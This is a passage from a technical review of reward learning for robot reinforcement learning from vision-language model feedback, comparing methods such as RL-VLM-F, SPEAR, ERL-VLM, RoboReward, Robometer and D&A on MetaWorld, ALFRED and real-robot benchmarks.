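| MetaWorld task | Text2Reward: code | RL-VLM-F: comparisons | SPEAR: code, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 34.8% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| Close a drawer | 95.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
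| Press a button | 53.7% | 17.9% | 67.0% |
| Push a football into a goal | 8.9% | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Close a door | 99.8% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Open a window | 87.7% | 69.2% | 84.9% |
| Average | 63.4% | 65.1% | 88.9% |

Rewards written as code and rewards learned from comparisons performed about equally well on average but failed on different tasks. Both baselines did worse here than in other reports. Xie and colleagues reported that Text2Reward's drawer reward outperformed the expert's, and Chen and colleagues reported 100% for RL-VLM-F on the drawer, though they used a different VLM and the best saved policies. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of access are equally useful.

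SPEAR's lead comes from a random policy as well as from the reward program. After the switch, the random policy sometimes takes over for part of an attempt, so that the agent keeps finding new situations. In a test with simulated labels, success was 24.8% with neither, 67.0% with the reward program alone, 73.6% with the random policy alone and 88.3% with both.

Wu and colleagues also trained SPEAR from scratch on a real robot arm. It used 720 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, 660 to open a window and 500 to push a ball. The drawer task took 18,200 steps of about one second each, or roughly five hours of movement, and a person had to reset the object after every 50 steps.

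Two methods from 2025 make the pairs easier to judge. *PRIMT* (2025) fills the buffer at the start with varied attempts generated by a language model, so that early comparisons are not all between aimless movements. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) draws the gripper's path onto the final image of each attempt. For attempts with nearly identical endings, this raised GPT-4o's label accuracy from 68% to 84%. Drawing the path requires the gripper's position and the camera's exact placement, both of which a real robot can normally provide.

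VARP's success rates on three MetaWorld tasks rose from below 50% to around 80%, but VARP changed the loss as well as adding the drawn paths. The loss also favours reward networks that give the current policy a high return. Singh and colleagues report that this reduces reward hacking. With too much weight, the same term would train the network to give high rewards to whatever the agent already does.

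### Cheaper labels and wrong labels

Large VLMs are slow, so another way to save time is to have a faster model label most pairs. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) used LIV, the similarity model trained on kitchen videos, to compare short clips. The system keeps labels that roughly agree with the reward network, reverses those that contradict it very strongly, and sends some of the uncertain cases to a person. With 1,000 human labels, it matched PEBBLE with 2,000 on five MetaWorld tasks. Without any human labels, this filtering gave no significant improvement, because a reward network trained on bad labels can't reliably identify them.

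The follow-up, ROVED, can send the uncertain cases to a large VLM instead. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROVED with 10,000 queries to Gemini 1.5 Pro did at least as well on a few MetaWorld tasks as RL-VLM-F with 20,000. Each query took about 5 seconds, so ROVED saved about 14 hours of query time per run. The similarity model needed less than 0.009 seconds per label.

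Changing the loss to tolerate wrong labels has helped less. With mean absolute error, the loss on each label is 1 − P instead of −ln P, so a wrong label can add at most 1. Luu and colleagues found that this improved RL-VLM-F only slightly, and they suspect that ambiguous pairs are a bigger problem than wrong labels. Müller and Kudenko found no benefit in their system. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) drops the reward network and trains the policy directly on the VLM's comparisons.

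Müller and Kudenko's main proposal is to limit the damage that wrong labels can do. Their method, VLM-PBRS, learns from comparisons as RL-VLM-F does, but uses the network's output as a potential Φ, an estimate of how promising a state is. The agent receives the task's sparse success reward r plus the change in potential:

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If opening the drawer halfway raises the potential from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent gains about 0.3, and it loses about the same amount if the drawer closes again. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel out. With the final potential set to zero, only −Φ(starting state) remains, which the agent cannot change. Wrong labels can therefore slow learning but cannot make a bad policy optimal.

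The experiments are consistent with the theory. When Müller and Kudenko added RL-VLM-F's reward directly to the success reward, it interfered with learning on three of five tasks, whereas VLM-PBRS improved on the success reward alone in all five. VLM-PBRS eventually learned to open a door even with an artificial annotator that was always wrong. It also worked about as well with 10 or 20 labels per round as with 40. However, VLM-PBRS needs a reliable success signal, which RL-VLM-F does not.

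## Learning a reward from AI ratings of images

A comparison ranks two images but doesn't establish whether either shows a success. ERL-VLM, which Luu and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead has the VLM rate one image, or each step of one clip, as bad, average or good. A reward network learns from these ratings, and the rest of the training loop works as in RL-VLM-F.

### The case against comparisons

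Luu and colleagues mainly object that a comparison carries little information. It has two possible answers, so it holds at most one bit, while a rating with three classes can hold log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. But a rating reaches that maximum only if the three classes are equally common. If 90% of the images are bad, 8% average and 2% good, a rating holds about 0.54 bits on average, less than a comparison between two visibly different images.

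Unlike comparisons, ratings can show how good an attempt is on its own. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed the method that ERL-VLM builds on, with people as the raters. They point out that a person comparing two poor attempts cannot report that both are poor, so the agent cannot learn how far it still is from the goal.

A comparison also needs two inputs, so the VLM has to process roughly twice as much as it does for a rating, which matters most for long clips. Luu and colleagues limited the number of queries rather than the number of images, so their experiments did not account for this advantage of ratings.

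White and colleagues' remaining objection to comparisons is that they work poorly for images that look alike. Given two closed drawers, the VLM may invent a difference, or it may answer −1, in which case RL-VLM-F discards the pair. Ratings avoid this problem because both drawers can be rated bad. But ratings cannot separate images within a class. A drawer open by 5 cm and one open by 10 cm may both be rated average, and White and colleagues accept that their method may learn a less refined reward than comparisons would.

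### What the VLM is asked

ERL-VLM queries the VLM in two stages, as RL-VLM-F does. For a MetaWorld image, the VLM first analyses the target object in relation to the task. It then receives a second prompt that repeats this analysis, and selects one of the rating classes. In one published example, the VLM described a drawer as "already slightly open" and rated the image average.

Some tasks need more than one image. Luu and colleagues also used ALFRED, a simulated home in which an agent follows instructions such as "Pick up the mug in the coffee maker". Here the VLM receives a clip and the list of actions taken. It describes what changed at each step and then rates every step. The prompt defines the classes:

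- **Bad:** the task is not completed.
- **Average:** the task is partly completed, or the step is critical for reaching the goal, for example because the target object comes into view.
- **Good:** the task is completed.

A single query to the VLM produced 12 labels, one for each step of a successful clip. The VLM rated the first ten steps "bad", the step where the agent looked down at the coffee maker "average", and the step where it picked up the mug "good".

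### Turning ratings into rewards

The reward network outputs a number, while the VLM's label is a class. White and colleagues connect the two by dividing the range of possible returns into one interval per class. The predicted return of a clip is the sum of its predicted rewards, and for a single image it is just the reward. The method rescales the returns so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If R is the rescaled return and class i lies between the boundaries Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁, the probability of that class is

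P(i) = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁))

The product (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative only when R lies inside the interval, so the class whose interval contains R always gets the highest probability. The constant k controls how sharply the probability falls outside the interval. White and colleagues describe k as a setting for how noisy the labels are.

The method sets the boundaries so that the number of images in each interval matches the number of labels in each class. Suppose a batch contains ten images, of which the VLM rated four bad, three average and three good. The method sorts them by predicted return and puts the first boundary halfway between the fourth and fifth. If those two have returns of 0.38 and 0.42, the boundary is 0.4. The next boundary goes between the seventh and eighth, say at 0.7. Some images may still be in the wrong interval, and training then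 corrects their rewards.

For an image with R = 0.5, the calculation is:

| Class | Interval | Product | Probability at k = 1 | Probability at k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Good | 0.7 to 1 | (−0.2) × (−0.5) = 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

White and colleagues use k = 30 to illustrate the formula. Luu and colleagues print it without k, which is equivalent to setting k = 1 and makes the three classes almost equally likely. Their code builds on White and colleagues' code, so it may include k even though the printed formula omits it.

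### Too many bad labels

An untrained agent fails nearly all the time, so most early labels are "bad", and many training batches contain no other class. Rescaling still stretches the returns in such a batch from 0 to 1, so the least bad image gets a return of 1, just as a fully open drawer would in a mixed batch. The "bad" class then covers the whole range, and the batch gives the network no information about what separates bad from average. Luu and colleagues found that the network tended to predict the dominant class for everything. The 0-to-1 scores that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024 probably had the same problem, which comparisons largely avoid.

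To correct for class imbalance, ERL-VLM uses stratified sampling, which puts examples from every class in each training batch, and weights the loss by class frequency. Nobody seems to have tried this on Wang and colleagues' scores, so the scores' poor results in 2024 may have been due more to imbalance than to the use of absolute judgements.

### Some wrong labels

The VLM's ratings are also unreliable. Luu and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate successful recordings ten times and compared its good and bad ratings with the benchmark's success test. The ratings were right 90% of the time for sweeping a cube into a hole, 67% for the football task and 65% for opening a drawer. They varied somewhat between repetitions, even with the VLM's randomness setting at zero.

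White and colleagues originally used cross-entropy loss, −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the class the rater chose. This loss has no upper limit, so one label that contradicts a confident prediction can outweigh many correct labels. ERL-VLM replaces it with mean absolute error, which is capped and which helped RL-VLM-F only slightly. Summed over the classes, this loss is 2(1 − P) for each image.

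Take an image with R = 0.2, which the network places well inside "bad", and let k be 30:

| VLM's label | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Average | 4.2 | 1.97 |
| Good | 13.2 | 2.00 |

At k = 1, cross-entropy would be 0.9 for the label "bad" and 1.4 for "good", so a wrong label could do little damage. But using mean absolute error made a large difference in the experiments, which suggests that the code may use a larger k than the printed formula.

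Mean absolute error helps protect ERL-VLM against wrong labels, but it also removes most of the distinction between a near miss and a gross error. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, although a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1, and explores fitting the ratings as numbers instead. The objection is only partly right for ERL-VLM, because with its ordered intervals, cross-entropy already penalizes "good" much more than "average" in the example. Mean absolute error, however, penalizes the two errors almost equally.

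### Results in simulation

Luu and colleagues compared ERL-VLM with RL-VLM-F and with two similarity rewards, CLIP and RoboCLIP. They used the same policy training settings for all the methods, with three runs each. ERL-VLM and RL-VLM-F both used feedback from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

On MetaWorld, the VLM answered 50 queries every 5,000 steps, up to 10,000 queries per task. In ALFRED, one policy had to learn 20 tasks in ten kitchens, which involved picking up an object, putting it somewhere, cooling it in the fridge or cleaning it under the tap. The budget was 1,500 queries for all 20 tasks, about 75 per task. Roughly 1,000 of them were used in a warm-up on a set of clips that already included human demonstrations.

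ERL-VLM outperformed the other image-based methods on six of these seven tasks and task types. The exception was presumably the drawer, where RL-VLM-F did about as well. In ALFRED, RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing, while ERL-VLM beat the benchmark's own sparse reward at picking up and putting down objects. With the VLM's average ratings, the agent can earn reward for bringing the right object into view, well before it finishes the task.

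The four ALFRED results are not independent, so they are closer to one large win for ratings than to four separate wins. In every kitchen, the agent must complete an instruction to pick something up before it can attempt the other task. An agent that never learns to pick up the tomato therefore also fails to cool it, however good its reward for cooling is.

Removing parts of the method in tests on the three MetaWorld tasks showed that both repairs helped. Switching to mean absolute error brought the largest gain over White and colleagues' original method. Balanced batches helped most on the drawer and sweeping tasks. Label smoothing, a common alternative that trains the network on slightly softened labels, did not work on the drawer task.

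### Two, three or four classes

Luu and colleagues found that four rating classes did worse than two or three on both tasks they tested, although more classes should carry more information. Two classes worked best for sweeping, where the cube is either in the hole or not, and three worked best for the drawer, which can be partly open. On a recording of a successful drawer attempt, the VLM's ratings were most consistent when it had three classes to choose from. With two, it sometimes rated an open drawer bad, and with four, it sometimes rated one bad or very bad.

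People have a similar limit on how many rating classes they can use well. In a study by White and colleagues, one of the researchers rated clips of a simulated running robot, and three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. With labels computed from the true reward, a walking robot learned best with five or six classes, but a four-legged robot did worse as the number of classes rose.

Luu and colleagues recommend checking the consistency of the VLM's ratings before choosing the number of classes for a new task. They did this with recordings of an expert completing the task. Following their example requires at least one such recording, a small addition to the image and sentence that ERL-VLM otherwise needs.

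### A real robot, trained on recordings

Luu and colleagues also tested ERL-VLM on a real Sawyer arm. People steered the arm through each task 50 times, and Gemini rated images from the recordings. The reward network learned from these ratings, and the policy then trained offline, using only the recordings. The policy's input was a camera image plus the position, rotation and state of the gripper, with no object coordinates.

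| Method | Sweep a bowl | Open a drawer | Pick up a banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the recorded actions | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Offline learning, reward only at the end of each recording | 57% | 37% | 30% |
| Offline learning, ERL-VLM's reward | 73% | 60% | 47% |

The last two methods used the same recordings, so the improvement between them is good evidence that the ratings helped. The physical set-up made progress easy to see, since the instruction for the drawer was to open it until a green line was fully visible. But the test did not include RL-VLM-F, so it does not show whether ratings work better than comparisons. It also does not show that a real robot can learn from ratings by trial and error, without demonstrations.

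### Do ratings beat comparisons?

Luu and colleagues attribute the failure of comparisons in ALFRED to the small budget. That is plausible, but comparisons also produced fewer labels from the same number of queries. A query about two clips produced at most one preference label, while a query about one clip produced a rating for every step. With 12 steps per clip, 75 queries would yield 900 ratings. The rating prompt also included an instruction to value steps that bring the target object into view, which the comparison prompt lacked.

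On MetaWorld each query concerned single images, so ratings had no advantage in numbers, but they still did better on sweeping and football. However, the rerun of RL-VLM-F used half as many queries as the original work and did worse on football than Wang and colleagues had reported. The prompts for the two methods also worded the tasks differently. For sweeping, the comparison prompt asked the VLM to minimise the distance between the cube and the hole, while the rating prompt asked whether the cube lay on the hole.

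Other experiments with RL-VLM-F show how its results vary with the number of comparisons:

| Experiment | Comparisons per task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luu and colleagues, ALFRED | About 75 | Almost no learning |
| Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* | 728 | 92% on opening a drawer, 39% on closing a door, 28% on pressing a button |
| Luu and colleagues, MetaWorld | Up to 10,000 | Level with ratings on the drawer, behind on sweeping and football |
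| Chen and colleagues, same three MetaWorld tasks | 50 per 1,000 steps | 100% on all three, counting the best saved policies |

Chen and colleagues collected comparisons five times as often as Luu and colleagues did and used a newer VLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their result shows that comparisons can be enough for all three tasks, at least by this lenient measure.

The 2026 experiment by Katkuri and colleagues shows that a reward can sometimes be learned from a small number of comparisons. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the VLM, 728 pairs were enough for the drawer, where the benchmark's own reward reached 86%. The learned reward fell short on the door and the button. The benchmark's reward reached 100% and 88% on those tasks in the same number of steps, so the comparisons clearly left something out. Even 728 pairs is almost ten times the 75 per task in ALFRED.

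Katkuri and colleagues also tested a different answer to the complaint about information, which is to have the VLM rank three to five images in one query. Their reward network learns from the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry that treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining image. For the ranking A, B, C, the probability is

P = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)) × exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + exp(r_C))

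A ranking of five images implies ten comparisons. With the best ranking size for this model, success rates reached 86% on the drawer, 54% on the door and 41% on the button. The last two figures are higher than RL-VLM-F's, but the differences could easily be due to chance, since each method had five runs and standard errors were as high as 20 percentage points. With one ranking of three images per round (182 queries in total), success on the drawer averaged 49% and ranged from 0% to 85% across runs. The study did not test ratings.

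Two studies compared ratings and comparisons without a VLM. White and colleagues had 20 people give each kind of feedback for 30 minutes. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and agents trained on the ratings did as well or better. This favours ratings when human time is the limit. Ratings also did better with computed labels and equal numbers of queries, but only with a suitable number of rating classes.

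In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) computed six kinds of feedback from the true rewards of ten simulated tasks, mostly walking robots and driving. Each reward network learned from a fixed set of 10,000 examples, so labels were plentiful. Other kinds of feedback matched or surpassed comparisons, but the best results generally came from scoring groups of similar situations, not from rating clips. Ratings and comparisons both lost accuracy as the researchers added errors. The clips came from agents at many stages of training, so the ratings didn't have the large share of early failures that ERL-VLM has to handle.

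The evidence for ratings is therefore strongest when queries are scarce and each one can return many labels, as in ALFRED. It does not establish that a single rating is more useful than a single comparison. Testing that would require comparing the two with the same VLM, the same task wording and equal numbers of labels at several budgets, which none of these studies did.

White and colleagues suggest using ratings for fast early learning, then comparisons to refine the reward. Comparisons could distinguish a drawer open by 5 cm from one open by 10 cm when both are rated average. However, images with the same rating tend to look alike, and a VLM is least reliable at comparing similar-looking images.

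## Reward models trained in advance on robot video

RL-VLM-F and ERL-VLM have to train a new reward network for every task. In 2025 and 2026, several groups instead each fine-tuned a VLM in advance on videos of many robots and tasks, then used it unchanged on new ones. Such a model needs only a video of the attempt and a sentence stating the goal.

A reward can hardly need less access than that. But the training videos needed labels, and a model that takes only pixels as input when in use may have learned from labels computed from simulator state.

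### How to label robot videos

Most robot recordings are successful demonstrations. They come without rewards, but elapsed time is a rough substitute. In a successful recording of T frames, frame t gets the progress label t/T, so nobody has to watch the video to label it. This assumes steady progress. If the arm spends the first half of a recording reaching for a drawer handle, the label reaches 0.5 while the drawer is still shut.

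A model trained only on successes would never learn what failure looks like. Real failures are scarcer in the public datasets, so researchers also make artificial ones from successful videos:

| Source of the label | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Time order | Frame 60 of 100 in a successful drawer recording | Progress 0.6 |
| Human score | A person gives a half-finished attempt 50 out of 100 | Progress 0.5 |
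| Clipped video | A successful recording that stops as the gripper reaches the handle | 2 out of 5 |
| Mismatched instruction | The drawer opens, but the instruction is to pick up a cup | 1 out of 5, or progress 0 |
| Rewound video | The drawer opens, then the video runs backwards | Progress rises, then falls |
| Known outcomes | One attempt succeeded and another failed | The first is better |

Artificial failures are easy to produce, but they show a robot that moves competently. A successful video cut short doesn't look like a real failure, such as a gripper slipping off a handle.

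### RoboReward: one score per attempt

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, an open-weight VLM from Alibaba, to watch a whole attempt and give it one score:

1. Nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
2. There is a small change toward the goal, but not enough.
3. There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
4. Only one minor requirement is unmet.
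5. Every requirement is met.

They chose this scale after a pilot study on three simulated tasks. VLMs learned from the simulator's own reward to predict either success or failure, a continuous progress value, or one of five progress levels. Policies trained with the two progress rewards learned nearly as fast as with the true reward, while those trained with the learned success-or-failure reward did much worse. People can also apply five levels more consistently than a continuous scale. More accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The released models were trained only on real-robot videos, which were labelled without simulator state.

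Those videos come from two collections, Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena. Open X-Embodiment pools about a million demonstrations from many laboratories and 22 types of robot. Lee and colleagues took at most 1,200 demonstrations from each of its datasets and gave each a score of 5. RoboArena contains tests of robot policies, many of them failures. People had scored these tests from 0 to 100, and Lee and colleagues converted the scores to the five levels.

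To get examples with lower scores from the demonstrations, the researchers clipped some videos and rewrote the instructions for others. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned what a score of 1, 2, 3 or 4 would require. A text-only Qwen3 model then wrote an instruction for each score, and GPT-5 mini checked the results. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove, the instruction "clean the pot on the stove" would count as no success, and an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf would count as partial progress because the robot moved the pepper. The training set has 45,072 scored examples.

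### The benchmark of 22 models

Lee and colleagues also built a test set, RoboRewardBench, with 2,831 examples whose labels a person had checked. They used it to compare 22 VLMs, including their own two. They measured each model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its scores and the correct ones. If a model answers 4, 2 and 5 where the correct scores are 5, 2 and 3, its error is (1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1.

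| Model | Error, average over 23 data sources | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

RoboReward 8B came first, ahead of much larger general models. It was less accurate on some sources, with an error of 1.394 on one two-armed robot.

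GPT-5 mini's second place calls for some caution, because the same model had planned and checked the artificial failures. The people who verified the test labels saw GPT-5 mini's reasoning before they accepted or rejected each one. On RoboArena, where the scores came from people, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the Qwen3-VL 8B model before fine-tuning. RoboArena supplies over a third of the test videos but counts as only one of 23 sources in the overall average, so the ranking mostly reflects agreement with the partly synthetic labels. This also favors RoboReward, which was trained on labels of the same kind. Fine-tuning lowered the 8B model's error by 25% overall but by only 9% on RoboArena.

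The same problem affects the evidence for artificial failures. Lee and colleagues retrained the 4B model without them:

| Training data | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or rewritten instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

They conclude that artificial failures are necessary for broad use, but these examples made no difference on RoboArena's natural failures. The large overall gain comes from test sources whose failures are also artificial, so it doesn't show that clips and rewritten instructions teach a model to recognise natural failures such as a slipping gripper. Artificial failures may still help with robots for which no natural failures are available, but this test can't show whether they do.

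### RoboReward on a real arm

In the real-robot test, a WidowX arm started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations but rarely completed the two test tasks. Lee and colleagues improved its performance with DSRL, which leaves the policy itself unchanged. The policy turns random noise into movements, and DSRL learns which noise to feed it. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, and the arm received one reward at the end of each attempt.

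| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model made for robotics, but it gave the top score to some obvious failures. RoboReward did far better on both tasks, though neither was in its training data. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the drawer result is 16 successes against 18 with the person's rewards, a difference that could easily be chance. The person gave only a success signal, while the models gave a score from 1 to 5, so a person who used all five levels might have done better still.

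### Robometer: progress and comparisons together

Time order cannot provide progress labels for a failed attempt, because its last frame is not at progress 1. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using failures only in comparisons. For example, a successful recording of "open the drawer" ranks above a failed one, no matter how far the failed attempt got.

Their model, built on Qwen3-VL 4B, receives an instruction and two videos during training. It learns to estimate progress at each frame of the first video, to detect when the task is complete, and to choose the better of the two. The training loss adds up the errors on all three:

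L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference

The progress output is a probability for each of ten intervals between 0 and 1. The reward is the average of the interval centres, weighted by these probabilities. For example, if the model puts 75% on the interval centred at 0.45 and 25% on the one centred at 0.55, the reward is 0.475. Once trained, the model needs only one video and gives a reward for every frame.

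Unlike the Bradley–Terry model in RL-VLM-F, which scores each input alone, Robometer processes both videos together, so it can relate details of one to details of the other. Liang and colleagues tried both versions and measured how well the resulting rewards ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's τ,

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

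which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing. According to the appendices of *Robometer*, the Bradley–Terry version reached 0.33 and the joint version 0.64.

The training data, called RBM-1M, has about 1.06 million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. The test recordings came from new scenes at three institutions:

| Reward model | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.64 |
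| Robometer, trained only on RoboReward's data | 0.55 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini, estimating progress from shuffled frames | 0.19 |

RoboReward is at some disadvantage here because ties get no credit, and a model with only five possible scores produces more of them. Robometer's own variants make a cleaner comparison. Robometer scored 0.31 when trained on progress labels alone, 0.54 with video comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed recordings added as well. The largest gain came from adding the comparisons, before training included any real failures.

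Liang and colleagues also tested Robometer against RL-VLM-F's prompt, with GPT-5 mini as the VLM. Given two attempts of different quality, Robometer chose the better one 82.5% of the time and RL-VLM-F 55.5%. But RL-VLM-F received only the final frame of each attempt, so the gap reflects both Robometer's access to whole videos and its training on robot data.

### Simulators in Robometer's training data

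About a tenth of RBM-1M comes from simulators, including 100 recordings from MetaWorld and more than 70,000 from ManiSkill. The progress labels in successful recordings follow time order, so they don't depend on simulator state, but simulator state probably helped to sort successes from failures. For LIBERO, a simulated household benchmark, Liang and colleagues replayed the demonstrations and dropped those that no longer succeeded, a check that would normally use the simulator's own success test. They made failures by adding random noise to the robot's actions.

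In real recordings, operators often keep recording after the task is done, so the last frames show no further progress. For each source, Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings, marked when the task was complete, and treated everything after a typical cut-off point as finished. This took about two minutes per source. Where the endings varied too much, they used the recordings only for comparisons. One collection had success labels from another VLM, and these were so unreliable that a filter removed 45% of its recordings.

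### Robometer on real robots

In the online tests, a Franka arm started with π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, and improved through DSRL. Robometer supplied the rewards and detected when an attempt had succeeded, so a person only had to put the objects back.

| Task | Starting policy | RoboReward 4B | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

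The bowl task took about 45 minutes of training. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. However, Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to score finished attempts, while this experiment also used it to reward progress during them. The experiment used the 4B model instead of the more accurate 8B one.

### Large Reward Models: labels from time alone

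Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, used no failures or human scores. They took eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording in 24 datasets, two of them simulated, and used time order as the only supervision. They trained three separate models from the same Qwen3-VL 8B: one estimates progress from a single image, one detects whether the task is complete, and one identifies which of two images is closer to the goal. The first image of the attempt can serve as an extra reference.

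Elapsed time is hard to judge from a single image. On held-out recordings, the progress model's average error was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that always answered 0.5 would have an error of about 0.27 if the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven labels, as the training frames are. But on attempts in ManiSkill3, a simulator absent from the training data, the progress model's estimates still separated good states from bad ones well, as judged by the simulator's own signals. The low accuracy may therefore be due more to using time as the label than to the model itself.

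Wu, Yuan and colleagues then used each reward to improve a policy in ManiSkill3 with PPO:

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B progress, without fine-tuning | 54.4% |
| Large Reward Models, comparison | 56.6% |
| Large Reward Models, completion | 57.0% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
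| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

This is one of the few direct measurements of how much privileged state adds, which was less than two percentage points. But even the simulator's reward improved the policy by only five points, so there was little room for the rewards to differ. Wu, Yuan and colleagues trained only one policy per reward, and repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by about two points. Training on the sum of the three rewards gave 55.3%, worse than training on any one of them.

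The real-robot results are clearer. The researchers recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them with the progress model, and retrained the policy to imitate the best ones. Success at opening a drawer rose from 47% to 62%, but fell to 18% when Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning chose the attempts. Success rose on all four tasks with the fine-tuned progress model, while with the original Qwen3-VL it rose on two and fell on two. The original model did slightly better than the progress model on pulling a tissue from a box (95% against 88%).

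### SOLE-R1: learning without a starting policy

The policies in these experiments had all learned from demonstrations before they were trained with the reward model. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test by starting policies from random initialisation. The reward model then has to detect progress in aimless movements, which hardly resemble demonstrations.

*SOLE-R1* describes a model that writes out its reasoning about the video at each time step before it estimates progress. The model was first trained with supervision on 10 million images and video frames and 4 million written chains of reasoning. Part of this data trains general reasoning about space and time, and the rest consists of synthesised robot videos with explanations and dense progress labels. The model was then trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. In experiments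 across 40 tasks, its rewards led to success on 24 unseen tasks, with the video and the instruction as the only inputs to the reward.

### TOPReward: no robot training at all

*TOPReward* (2026) avoids collecting robot data by using an ordinary VLM in an unusual way. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task, then asks whether this is true. Instead of reading the VLM's answer, the method reads the probability that the next word is "True":

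r_t = ln P("True" | video up to time t, instruction)

If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.8 as the drawer opens, the reward rises from about −3.0 to −0.2. With other wording, the VLM may answer "False" in both cases or "True" in both, but the probability can still change gradually.

The method needs a VLM that provides these probabilities, and many commercial models don't. It also works less well when a service wraps every prompt in a chat format, as Gemini's does. Other groups have found it weak at telling good attempts from bad ones. Its Kendall's τ was only 0.13 in Liang and colleagues' tests, and training with it in ManiSkill3 left the policy worse than before. The prompt may be part of the problem, since its wording suggests success before the VLM has judged anything.

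### Newer general models have caught up

RoboReward's lead over general models did not last. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, give more recent results on RoboRewardBench, here beside some earlier ones:

| Judge | Robot-specific training | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | No | 0.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra with D&A | No | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 0.66 |
| RoboReward 8B | Yes | 0.665 |
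| Gemini 3 Flash with D&A | No | 0.70 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | Yes | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, asked directly | No | 0.92 |

D&A ("Describe and Assess") is a prompting method that uses three separate queries. First, a VLM uses the instruction and the video to list the objects in the scene, whether or not they matter for the task. It then describes the video using this list but not the instruction. Finally, it receives the description and the instruction, writes down what success would look like, and scores the description against that. Memmel and colleagues separate the steps because a VLM that knows the goal tends to report progress toward it. Gemini 3 Flash improved a lot with this method. GPT-5.5 reached the same error as GPT-6 Astra without it, so the strongest models may need it less, at least on this benchmark.

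On Robometer's test recordings, D&A raised Kendall's τ to 0.71 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 with Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 0.65 for Robometer. Gemini 4 Argon did equally well when asked directly, and Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google had trained it on these recordings. To test finer understanding of scenes and instructions, they also made 54 recordings that none of the models had seen, of tasks such as weighing out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans. GPT-6 Astra with D&A scored 0.79 on these, compared with 0.56 for Robometer and 0.43 for RoboReward. Four members of the team had also worked on Robometer, which makes its lower scores more credible.

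D&A also worked on real robots. With D&A, a Franka arm that kept grabbing an ice cream cone instead of a banana improved from 10% to 100% success in about 90 minutes, while with TOPReward it ended at 5%. In two tests with recorded data on a two-armed robot, D&A's scores led to higher success rates than Robometer's.

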